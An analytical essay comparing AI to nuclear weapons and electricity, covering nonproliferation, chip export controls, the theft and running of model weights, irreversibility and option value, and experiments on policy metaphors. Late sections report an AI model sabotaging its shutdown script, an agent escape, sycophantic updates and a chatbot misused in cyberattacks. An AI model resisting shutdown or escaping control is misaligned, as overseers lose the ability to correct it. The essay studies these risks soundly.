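The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has not stopped every country that wanted nuclear weapons from building them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons program, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War in 1991. Member states then let the International Atomic Energy Agency look for undeclared nuclear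 activities as well as check declared ones. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The treaty is politically weak. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*), and those of 2015 and 2022 had deadlocked over other regional disputes. Still, a containment regime can be worth having even if it fails several times. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later nine countries have them.

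Countries accept nuclear inspectors partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other activities. Someone who counts fuel rods in a German power station learns almost nothing about the German army. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but those secrets concerned nuclear technology. A large data centre is much more awkward to inspect because the same chips may train a new model one day and handle a bank's or a defence ministry's records the next.

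Some researchers have tried to copy the NPT's bargain anyway. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. The obvious benefit to share is access to hosted models, which would take the place of the NPT's reactors. But a country that relied on hosted models would give up more than an NPT member does, because it could lose access in an afternoon, as Fable 5's foreign users found in June 2026. A country with a reactor and a few years' fuel can keep generating power during a dispute with its supplier.

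### Can anyone uninvent the bomb?

Buffett's genie metaphor implies that once people know how to build something, nobody can make them forget. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this is largely wrong about nuclear weapons. Bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people can't fully write down, as with riding a bicycle. If designers retire without training successors, a later generation would have the textbooks but would have to reinvent much of the craft.

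*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is a newspaper summary of research by Mackenzie and Spinardi, who drew on the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected that turning fissile material into a bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task was too simple. According to the article, the laboratory ended up needing several thousand people. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists, who were among the best in Europe, still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

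The Soviet case is weaker evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge than it looks. The Soviets spent much of the four years building reactors and producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, and perfect instructions would not have sped up that work much. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the effort of producing plutonium, and they concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, begins with a list of requirements that includes fissile material, chemists, money and a test site. Tacit knowledge seems to be one obstacle among several, and probably not the largest.

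South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six, using highly enriched uranium. As the Cold War and white rule were coming to an end, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk told the world about the bombs in 1993. IAEA inspectors went through the enrichment plant's operating records to check that the uranium the country declared matched what the plant could have made.

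South Africa kept most of that uranium, enough for several bombs, under safeguards. Some of the people who built the first six are presumably still alive. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, so he would not call this a failure. A country can dismantle its warheads and keep the factories, scrap the factories too, or even give up the power reactors that would help it start again. Each step makes rearmament slower and more expensive, but Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state determined to rebuild, whatever it took, probably could.

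People can lock up the material for nuclear weapons and let the skills for building them fade. A government that changes its mind then needs years of conspicuous work to build a bomb. "You can't uninvent it" is therefore true of the bomb only in the weak sense that people can't erase the idea.

AI research also involves a lot of tacit knowledge. Engineers who train very large models learn from experience which data to mix and what to do when a training run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong. If they all stopped, much of this knowledge would fade. But someone who has the file of finished weights can run the model without knowing how it was made.

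### A terabyte in two hours

In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement. A model's weights can't be removed from a country in the same way, because they are files and anyone who has them can keep a copy.

A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte (a trillion bytes) if each number is stored in a single byte. At eight bits to a byte, that is 8 trillion bits, which an office connection carrying a billion bits a second can send in about 2.2 hours. Storing the numbers more precisely, at two bytes each, doubles the file size and the transfer time. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so a thief may not need a connection.

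Safeguards like the IAEA's would not help detect the copying of an AI model's weights, because they work mainly by checking whether any material is missing. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the next count will be 8 kg short, but copying the weights leaves the original file in place.

Anyone who has the file also needs enough fast memory to hold the model's weights while it runs. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. In practice an operator would use 16, in two standard servers, to leave room for the text the model is working on. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $48 an hour. The operator also needs the right software, which is mostly free, and about as much electricity as a dozen or so homes use on average.

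This is beyond most private individuals but easily within reach of a medium-sized company or a criminal gang. It also gets easier over time, because programmers can halve the memory needed by squeezing each number into half a byte, with some loss of quality, and each generation of chips holds more. Plutonium doesn't get cheaper like this. But 16 chips can serve only a modest number of users at once. Running a hundred thousand busy copies would take an enormous data centre, which other people would probably notice.

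### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

Training is a different matter from running, and the difference is easy to estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore require:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so training the model in 100 days would take about 35,000 of them. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of its parameters, it would need about 3,500 chips. Training it in that time therefore takes roughly 200 to 2,000 times as many chips as running one copy.

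*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes at length the best argument for treating chips like uranium. It argues that large collections of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and use a great deal of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count them, and very few companies can make the best ones. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages.

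They also acknowledged that the parallel has limits. They wanted controls to exempt small amounts of computing because chips have many harmless uses. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, whereas no discovery is likely to make a bomb work with a gram of plutonium.

American officials have relied on a rival's shortages before, but shortages tend to last only until a powerful government decides to end them. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union had only poor uranium ore and would need a "revolution" in extraction to use it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's own science advisers, were about right when they warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials.

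In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker drew on the record of nuclear arms control and was cautiously optimistic that inspectors could verify an agreement to limit AI training. He thought that, with preparation, the problems of checking on large AI projects could be reduced to about the level that nuclear negotiators had managed. That preparation is demanding. Engineers would have to develop ways to confirm what chips have been doing without exposing the owner's secrets, and governments would have to set up a partial inspection system early so that they could extend it quickly in a crisis. The Baruch Plan failed because of the same secrecy problem, and Baker's optimism is hard to share without a technical solution to it.

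Chips also differ from uranium in that people can use them from another continent. For years American export rules covered shipments of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre elsewhere in Asia, train a model and download the weights. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

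The rule may have a real effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. But this would only delay Chinese developers, and the policy has a drawback. A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer at any time, which is more control than a seller has over an exported chip. Once Chinese companies have moved to chips made at home, the American government will have no access left to cut off.

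### Hosted models and open-weight models

Containing a hosted model mostly means keeping its weights secret, and the developer has some tools that Groves lacked. It can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At a million bits a second, the terabyte that took 2.2 hours would take about three months, which gives the security staff a fair chance of noticing. A popular service sends out a lot of text, so the limit would have to apply to individual machines and not just to the building. The developer can also eliminate the model by deleting every copy, if it knows where they all are.

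Competitors can still acquire some of a hosted model's abilities without stealing it, by training their own models on its answers. This is called distillation. An employee with the right password could steal the model itself, and strict security may not prevent it. Klaus Fuchs passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union despite the project's military guards and censored mail. One successful theft would end containment for that model, although the thief would still need chips to use it widely and would not automatically get the next version. A developer that expects to stay ahead could tolerate such a theft. It would matter much more if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single copy in the wrong hands would be enough to do so.

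Open-weight models are a simpler case, because nobody can take back the file once people have downloaded it. By 2026 the models available this way were very capable. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web, so the terabyte in the calculation above is realistic. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo completed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The gap is noticeable, but a model that completes about two-thirds of the tasks is useful to almost anyone, including people whom export officials would not approve.

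Governments could still make a released model less common. Websites could stop offering the file, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and most businesses would obey a ban. These measures would be worth taking if the model turned out to be dangerous only when thousands of copies worked together, because running that many copies takes large data centres. They would do little to stop a small group running the model on two servers, and such a group will need less equipment each year. If a model is dangerous even in the hands of a small group, the last good opportunity to contain it is before release, while the developer has the only copies.

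## Can harm be corrected, and when is it worth waiting?

A developer that holds back a dangerous model also holds back the good it would have done. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how well people could correct the harm if releasing the model proved to be a mistake. Most people think of electrical accidents as fixable and nuclear ones as permanent. This contrast is more accurate for accidents than for stopping or withdrawing the technologies, but it leaves out how many people each technology kills.

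### How electricity became safer

Early electric lighting killed people in the street. In February 1890 the Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* printed a New York correspondent's count from official records. Lighting wires had killed 116 Americans in nine years, including 25 in New York City in the previous two. Experts put the national toll nearer 200. The trade journal *Electrician* called the danger much exaggerated and accused "interested parties" of spreading alarm. Thomas Edison and the gas companies certainly had an interest. Edison sold direct current and wanted to prohibit the alternating current his rivals sold, and the gas companies were losing customers to both.

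New York already had a law requiring companies to bury their wires, but the companies fought it in court. On 11 October 1889 a live wire killed a Western Union worker above a street corner, and thousands of people watched his body hang there for more than an hour. According to a history by CUNY, the city's public university, the courts then refused to grant the companies further injunctions. Over the next few years the poles came down and thousands of wires went underground. New Yorkers did not permanently return to gas. Sullivan (1995), in *Fearing electricity*, writes that Americans of the period both wanted and feared such inventions.

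Fire insurers had a more direct reason to act, since they paid for the damage. By 1881 one of them had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. New York's insurers wrote wiring rules, which the National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted in 1882, according to the chronology *NEC History and Purpose*. Other groups wrote their own, and by 1895 the country had five conflicting codes. In 1897, delegates from electrical, insurance and architectural associations agreed on a single code, the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*. The organisers had first sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*.

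A wiring code does little to prevent fires that start in faulty switches, so insurers also paid for product tests. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the testing company's authorised history, traces these tests to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where miles of untried wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster. The insurers considered refusing cover, but issued policies after they had William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspect the site. Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire station the next year. From 1906 it awarded labels to products that met its standards. About half of the products submitted passed, and manufacturers paid the fee either way. Inspectors also visited the factories, which made it harder for a company to submit a good sample and then sell bad copies.

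All this depended on a steady supply of small accidents. An insurer who saw several fires start in the same kind of socket could tell the people writing the code. An inspector could then reject the next building that used that socket, and the owner had a reason to comply because approved wiring meant cheaper insurance. The process was still slow. A new edition of the fire code came out every two years, but a quarter of a century after the deaths in New York, the Bureau of Standards' *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915) found that the country still had no generally accepted construction rules for protecting life. The bureau's draft also spared owners expensive changes to existing equipment unless the equipment was seriously dangerous.

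Corrections continued through the twentieth century. In the 1970s the code began to require ground-fault circuit interrupters, which compare the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. If less comes back, some may be passing through a person, and the device cuts the power in a fraction of a second. Electrocutions in the United States fell from an average of 1,101 a year in 1971–1980 to 246 a year in 2011–2020, according to *Download the GFCI Code Book* from ESFI, an electrical safety foundation that campaigns for these devices. ESFI attributes most of the decline to them, though better-insulated tools and appliances probably helped too.

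Engineers corrected electrical technology so that the same accident became less likely, but they could not repair the harm to people who had already died. When people call electricity's dangers correctable, they can usually mean only that engineers can reduce the risk of future accidents.

Tests also catch only the harms that testers look for. The first official report from Merrill's laboratory, in March 1894, found that asbestos paper was fireproof but a poor insulator. Fire-safety experts then helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, where Underwriters Laboratories says it saved many lives. It also killed people who inhaled its fibres. Cancers caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear, so Merrill could have run fire tests for a year without discovering the danger.

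### What Chernobyl left behind

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. The fire lasted ten days and contaminated more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, according to the IAEA. About 350,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the United Nations' *On Chernobyl Disaster Day, UN Secretary-General calls for remembering the past* (2026). By 2015 doctors in the worst-affected areas had registered about 20,000 thyroid cancers among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. The UN Information Service reports that a UN scientific committee attributes one in four of these, about 5,000, to radiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending on clean-up and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars.

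Radioactive decay does much of the cleaning, but slowly. Caesium-137, one of the main contaminants, has a half-life of about 30 years, so the fraction left after 40 years is:

0.5^(40/30) ≈ 0.40

The caesium from Chornobyl will take about 200 years to fall to 1 percent of its original amount. In the meantime, trees take it up from the soil and return it in their dead leaves, and fires and floods can release more of it into rivers. *Four decades after Chornobyl* (Igarashi, Yoschenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forty years of measurements and concluded that for contaminants this persistent, "returning to baseline is unrealistic".

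Some popular accounts go further, such as a Kyiv Post report, citing the IAEA, that people will be unable to live safely near the plant for 24,000 years. That number is probably the half-life of plutonium-239, which is present in much smaller amounts. A half-life is the time it takes for half the atoms to decay, so it isn't an estimate of when land will be safe.

Some of the abandoned land is already usable. *A protocol for the radiological assessment for agricultural use of land* (Smith, Levchuk and colleagues, 2025) studied a 100-hectare field outside the exclusion zone and calculated that crops grown there would meet Ukraine's legal limits and that farm workers would receive only a small radiation dose. The University of Portsmouth's *New research offers hope for safe agricultural revival in Chornobyl-affected lands* (2025) says that up to 20,000 hectares could return to farming. Officials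 had not reclassified any abandoned land since they set the criteria in 1991, so part of the damage has lasted for political reasons. The method does not work for peaty soils, though, where plants take up far more caesium. The exclusion zone, about 4,200 square kilometres, remains uninhabited.

The structures built to contain a nuclear accident can themselves need repair. In February 2025 a Russian drone pierced the steel shelter over the ruined reactor at Chornobyl. A full repair will cost €500 million and has to be finished by 2030, before corrosion sets in, according to Mukhina (2026) in *G7 pledges 260 million euros to repair Chornobyl's shield*. Hagen (2026) reports in *300 Millionen für Reparatur von Tschernobyl-Hülle zugesagt* that Germany and other countries had promised more than €300 million by November 2026.

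### Deaths per unit of electricity

Chernobyl is a poor guide to how many people nuclear power usually kills. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
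| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, nearly all of the latter caused by the evacuation and not by radiation. Dividing by all the nuclear electricity the world produced from 1965 to 2021 gives:

(433 + 2,314) / 96,876 ≈ 0.03

Critics of the nuclear industry consider 433 far too low because it leaves out most of the cancers that small doses may eventually cause. Some project as many as 60,000 deaths. With that number, the same calculation gives about 0.64, still well below gas and about one-fortieth of coal. The coal figure may also be too low, since it comes from European power stations with good pollution controls. Our World in Data suspects the worldwide rate is four to nine times higher.

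Nuclear power is one of the safest ways of making electricity, and closing reactors and burning more coal will probably cause more deaths, as it seems to have done in Germany. Chernobyl shows that a nuclear accident can make a region uninhabitable for generations, which the table doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that nuclear power is unusually deadly.

### Average harm and rare harm

The hydropower figure is an average that depends heavily on one event. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in China failed and killed about 171,000 of the roughly 176,000 people who died in hydropower accidents between 1965 and 2021. Without that failure, hydropower would look about as safe as wind.

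Each death from coal is as permanent as a death at Chernobyl. But coal kills people at a fairly steady rate, so researchers can count the deaths and a government can reduce next year's by fitting filters or closing plants. People have much less chance to learn from a disaster that happens once in fifty years. Suppose it has the same probability p every year. The chance of getting through n years without one is:

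(1 − p)^n

If the chance of a disaster were 26 percent each year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of ten years without one, which is about the conventional cutoff for statistical significance. Ten years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that one is unlikely. They are even weaker evidence for AI, because last year's record comes from different systems than the ones in use this year.

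Harm would be hardest to correct if it took away people's ability to make corrections. After Chernobyl, engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the other reactors of the same design to make a similar explosion less likely. They could do this because the accident left engineers and their institutions in place.

### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out when a risk of permanent damage is a reason to wait. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model for a piece of land that an owner can either develop or preserve. The owner can develop preserved land later but cannot restore developed land, and nobody yet knows which use will be better.

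An owner who ignores the chance of learning more works out the average value of each use and picks the higher. An owner who waits until the facts are known can pick the better use in every possible future. The difference between the two results is the option value:

option value = average of the best choice in each future − best of the average choices

The value of being able to wait is never negative, because a person who can adapt to the facts does at least as well as one who has to commit beforehand. This is true even for people who don't mind risk. But Fisher stresses that the ability has value only if the person learns something by waiting.

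An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a new technology. Deploying it now brings 10 units of early benefit. Later, there is a 90 percent chance that it proves good and brings another 50 units, and a 10 percent chance that it proves disastrous. The disaster does 300 units of harm unless the technology's owners can stop it in time, in which case it does none.

Deploying a technology that can be stopped: 10 + (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 0) = 55

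Deploying one that cannot be stopped: 10 + (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 300) = 25

Waiting, then deploying only if it proves good: 0.9 × 50 = 45

So the owners should deploy the technology if they can stop it and wait if they can't, even though it is very likely to be good in both cases. When they can't stop it, waiting means they give up the early gain of 10 but avoid an average loss of 30.

Small changes to the example show that waiting can help or hurt, though both supporters and critics of delay tend to assume it always does one or the other. If the owners learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble later without the early 10, and waiting is worth only 15. If they do learn, but the delay forfeits 25 of benefit, perhaps because patients go without a treatment or a rival takes the market, waiting is worth 20. Deploying at once is worth 25, so it is better in both cases.

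| Situation | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Can be stopped | 55 | 45 |
| Cannot be stopped | 25 | 45 |
| Cannot be stopped, and waiting teaches nothing | 25 | 15 |
| Cannot be stopped, and delay forfeits 25 | 25 | 20 |

Most real cases fall between these. If the tests done during a delay would reveal only some disasters but never raise a false alarm, waiting beats deploying when the tests would catch more than a third of the disasters. If the off switch sometimes fails, or nobody notices the problem in time to use it, deploying now beats waiting for tests that are always right only if the owners would stop the disaster more than two times in three.

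The answer depends on the 10 percent chance of disaster, and nobody has a good estimate of that probability for advanced AI. With a loss of 300, waiting is better if the chance of disaster is above about 3 percent. With a loss of 30,000, the threshold falls to one in 3,000, and if the loss is human extinction, almost any suspicion would seem to justify waiting. Taken that far, the argument would block nearly every powerful invention. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies while regulators wait for more evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its account of option value that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too.

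### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why people so often face the worst version of this choice. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Asbestos is an example. In 1894 any builder could have done without it, but no test had shown a reason to. By the time the harm was clear, asbestos was in the walls of many buildings, and removing it was also dangerous.

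If effects cannot be foreseen, people learn nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth 15 in the example. Collingridge thought people should put less effort into forecasting and more into keeping a technology easy to change after it has spread. The example supports him, because being able to stop the technology raises the value of deploying it from 25 to 55. That is 10 more than the best alternative when waiting would be informative (45), and 30 more when it would not (25).

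The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, for which Yoshua Bengio led about a hundred experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like this one. Governments may impose useless rules if they act early, or be too late if they wait for proof. A gradual release can help with both problems, because the developer learns from real use while few people depend on the system. But it reveals only the harms that appear at a small scale. In a trial with a thousand users, the developer might discover that a model gives bad medical advice, but would learn little about what happens when every employer uses the model at once.

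### Which of AI's harms can people correct?

Faulty products are AI's closest match to bad wiring. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their bad ideas. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw it three days after its release. Bad wiring can take decades to correct. As many as 43 million American homes still lack ground-fault protection, according to ESFI, half a century after the code began to require it. Companies can sometimes repair the damage with money too. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained references invented by AI.

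Other product failures cannot be undone. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month and later denied responsibility in court. Optimists can fairly say that electricity also became safer through fixes made after people were harmed, only more slowly. Others worry that an update reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, so one that did slow damage, as asbestos did, could harm many of them before anyone noticed. The optimists have the stronger case for faults that users can see, but it is too early to tell for slow effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

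Cyberattacks are harder to correct. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The company banned the accounts and warned the victims. A victim can restore deleted files from a backup and change its passwords, but it can't make stolen records private again. In June 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that delays caused by a cyberattack the year before had contributed to a patient's death, though there was no sign that the attackers had used AI.

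The main reason for optimism here is that defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses and fix them first. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and many take months to do so. A short delay can be unusually valuable because, if a developer gives defenders a new model a few weeks before everyone else, they can remove some of the dangers as well as learn about them.

The evidence on jobs supports both sides. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

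Governments can compensate people who lose their jobs, though rarely in full, and many find other work. A study of Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in the 1980s found that they were still earning about a quarter less than expected several years later. Lost skills can also come back with practice, as they presumably would for the Polish doctors who found fewer growths when working without AI. Recovering skills is much harder if a profession stops training beginners. Governments would probably learn little about these effects on jobs and skills by holding back AI, since the effects appear only when employers reorganise. They would do better to measure the effects as they happen and keep some training places open, so that employers can still change course.

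The two sides differ most over loss of human control. People who regard AI as a normal technology can compare even the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 to past electrical accidents, since the damage was limited and other companies could learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this kind of learning will fail once an AI system is capable enough to prevent people from correcting it. People would then have no second attempt, and lessons from weaker systems may not carry over.

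The experimental evidence is just as open to dispute. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 7 of 100 runs, although it had been told to allow the shutdown. Sceptics can point out that this was an artificial test with nothing at stake, and that developers can train a model out of the habit. But the concern is what a more capable model might do if it resisted shutdown, and training might teach such a model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The test shows that today's training doesn't reliably produce obedience, but nothing published so far shows how likely a permanent loss of control is.

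The case for waiting is therefore stronger for loss of control than for faulty products or lost jobs, but it depends on what researchers do with the time. They would need to find ways to tell dangerous systems from safe ones, or to make dangerous systems easier to stop. If a company pauses without making progress on either, it only delays the gamble, which in the example reduces the gamble's value from 25 to 15.

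## Do these comparisons change policy?

Altman told G20 ministers that refusing AI would be like refusing electricity, and Buffett said that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the genie was out of the bottle. The evidence that such comparisons change ordinary readers' minds is mixed, and the evidence that they change government decisions is weaker still.

### Where a metaphor might act

Matthijs Maas, in *AI is Like…*, describes five stages at which a metaphor can influence what happens to a technology.

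Metaphors can influence a technology as early as its invention. Some scholars argue that engineers kept believing in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1 partly because people had begun to call the electric car a "computer on wheels". Metaphors can also hold a field back. In the early 1950s Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet engineers went on building computers for the army, but the idea of a thinking machine became suspect, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

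Metaphors then affect who studies a technology. For example, comparing software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to study how code affects people. Later, metaphors affect the political agenda. Campaigners helped get blinding lasers and landmines banned by emphasizing the injuries they caused, though the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

Once an issue is on the agenda, a metaphor can make some policies look more natural than others. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" are also suggesting that AI's main problems need an international answer. In the last stage, legislation and the courts, a metaphor can affect who is liable. If American judges treat a chatbot like a search engine, its owner may escape liability for some of what it writes, but the owner may be liable if they treat it as a provider of content.

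The claim about courts is the easiest to believe, because judges are supposed to reason from similar cases and they publish their reasons. Some of the other examples have obvious rival explanations. Engineers, for example, may have stuck with electric cars because batteries were improving.

Maas also lists what each of his 55 analogies emphasises to policymakers. "The new electricity", which he groups with fire and the internal combustion engine, draws attention to how widely people can use AI, how it affects industry and who gains from it. "Nuclear weapons" draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. Neither entry includes anything about switching a technology off or repairing damage. If Maas is right, the two comparisons may affect which officials get involved more than what officials believe about reversibility. Comparing AI to electricity would naturally put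 economic ministries in charge, while comparing it to nuclear weapons would put defence ministries in charge.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime statistics in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The others mostly wanted social reforms such as better schools.

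Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's w, where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. It comes from χ², which measures how far the answers depart from what one would expect if the metaphor made no difference. The researchers could classify 455 of the answers, so:

w = √(χ² / N) = √(13.94 / 455) ≈ 0.18

Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. Most pointed to the statistics.

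Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested how the effect worked. A single word in the opening sentence, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce it. The effect disappeared when people merely supplied a synonym for the word before reading a text without the metaphor. In another pair of experiments, people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, and the metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the text but not at the end. So it seems to work by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If the same is true of ministers, a comparison in the first line of a briefing matters more than a slogan they hear after they know the facts.

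In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found a similar effect when people picked from a list of policies. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up that study and found no effect in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked people's opinions before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever word the text used.

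The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967. They analysed 1,026 people in the fourth experiment and again detected no effect.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to understand one of the five policies differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated them at 37 in 2014. When they counted that option as reform, the effect reappeared, both in the fourth Dutch-led experiment and in a new one with 526 people. They also noted that only 350 people in the fourth experiment had read the original text with one of the two metaphors.

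| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, first | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, fourth | 1,026 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, both teams' data recoded | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options only | 521 | 61% | 53% |

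Recoding an answer after seeing the data is always a little suspicious, even with new ratings to justify it. The gap between 34 and 30 percent is also small enough to arise by chance about one time in six, and it became statistically significant only in a model that controlled for factors such as age, sex and politics. The last experiment is more convincing because it left out the ambiguous option, but its effect was tiny (w = 0.09). Republicans and Democrats in that experiment differed by 22 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the beast and virus groups, whereas in 2011 the researchers had reported that a metaphor could make a bigger difference than party.

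So a single word probably shifts some people's opinions a little. A shift of eight points could decide a close referendum, but it seems unlikely to decide whether a government licenses AI models, because ministers also hear from companies, security agencies and voters.

### Experiments on AI

AI could be different from crime, because most people have had opinions about crime for years but are still making up their minds about AI. The experiment closest to the contrast between electricity and nuclear technology is probably in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues. In a nationally representative online survey, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference by themselves. Pandora's box is close to Buffett's genie, since both images involve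 releasing something that nobody can put back. But describing AI as progress also implies that it will turn out well, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an image.

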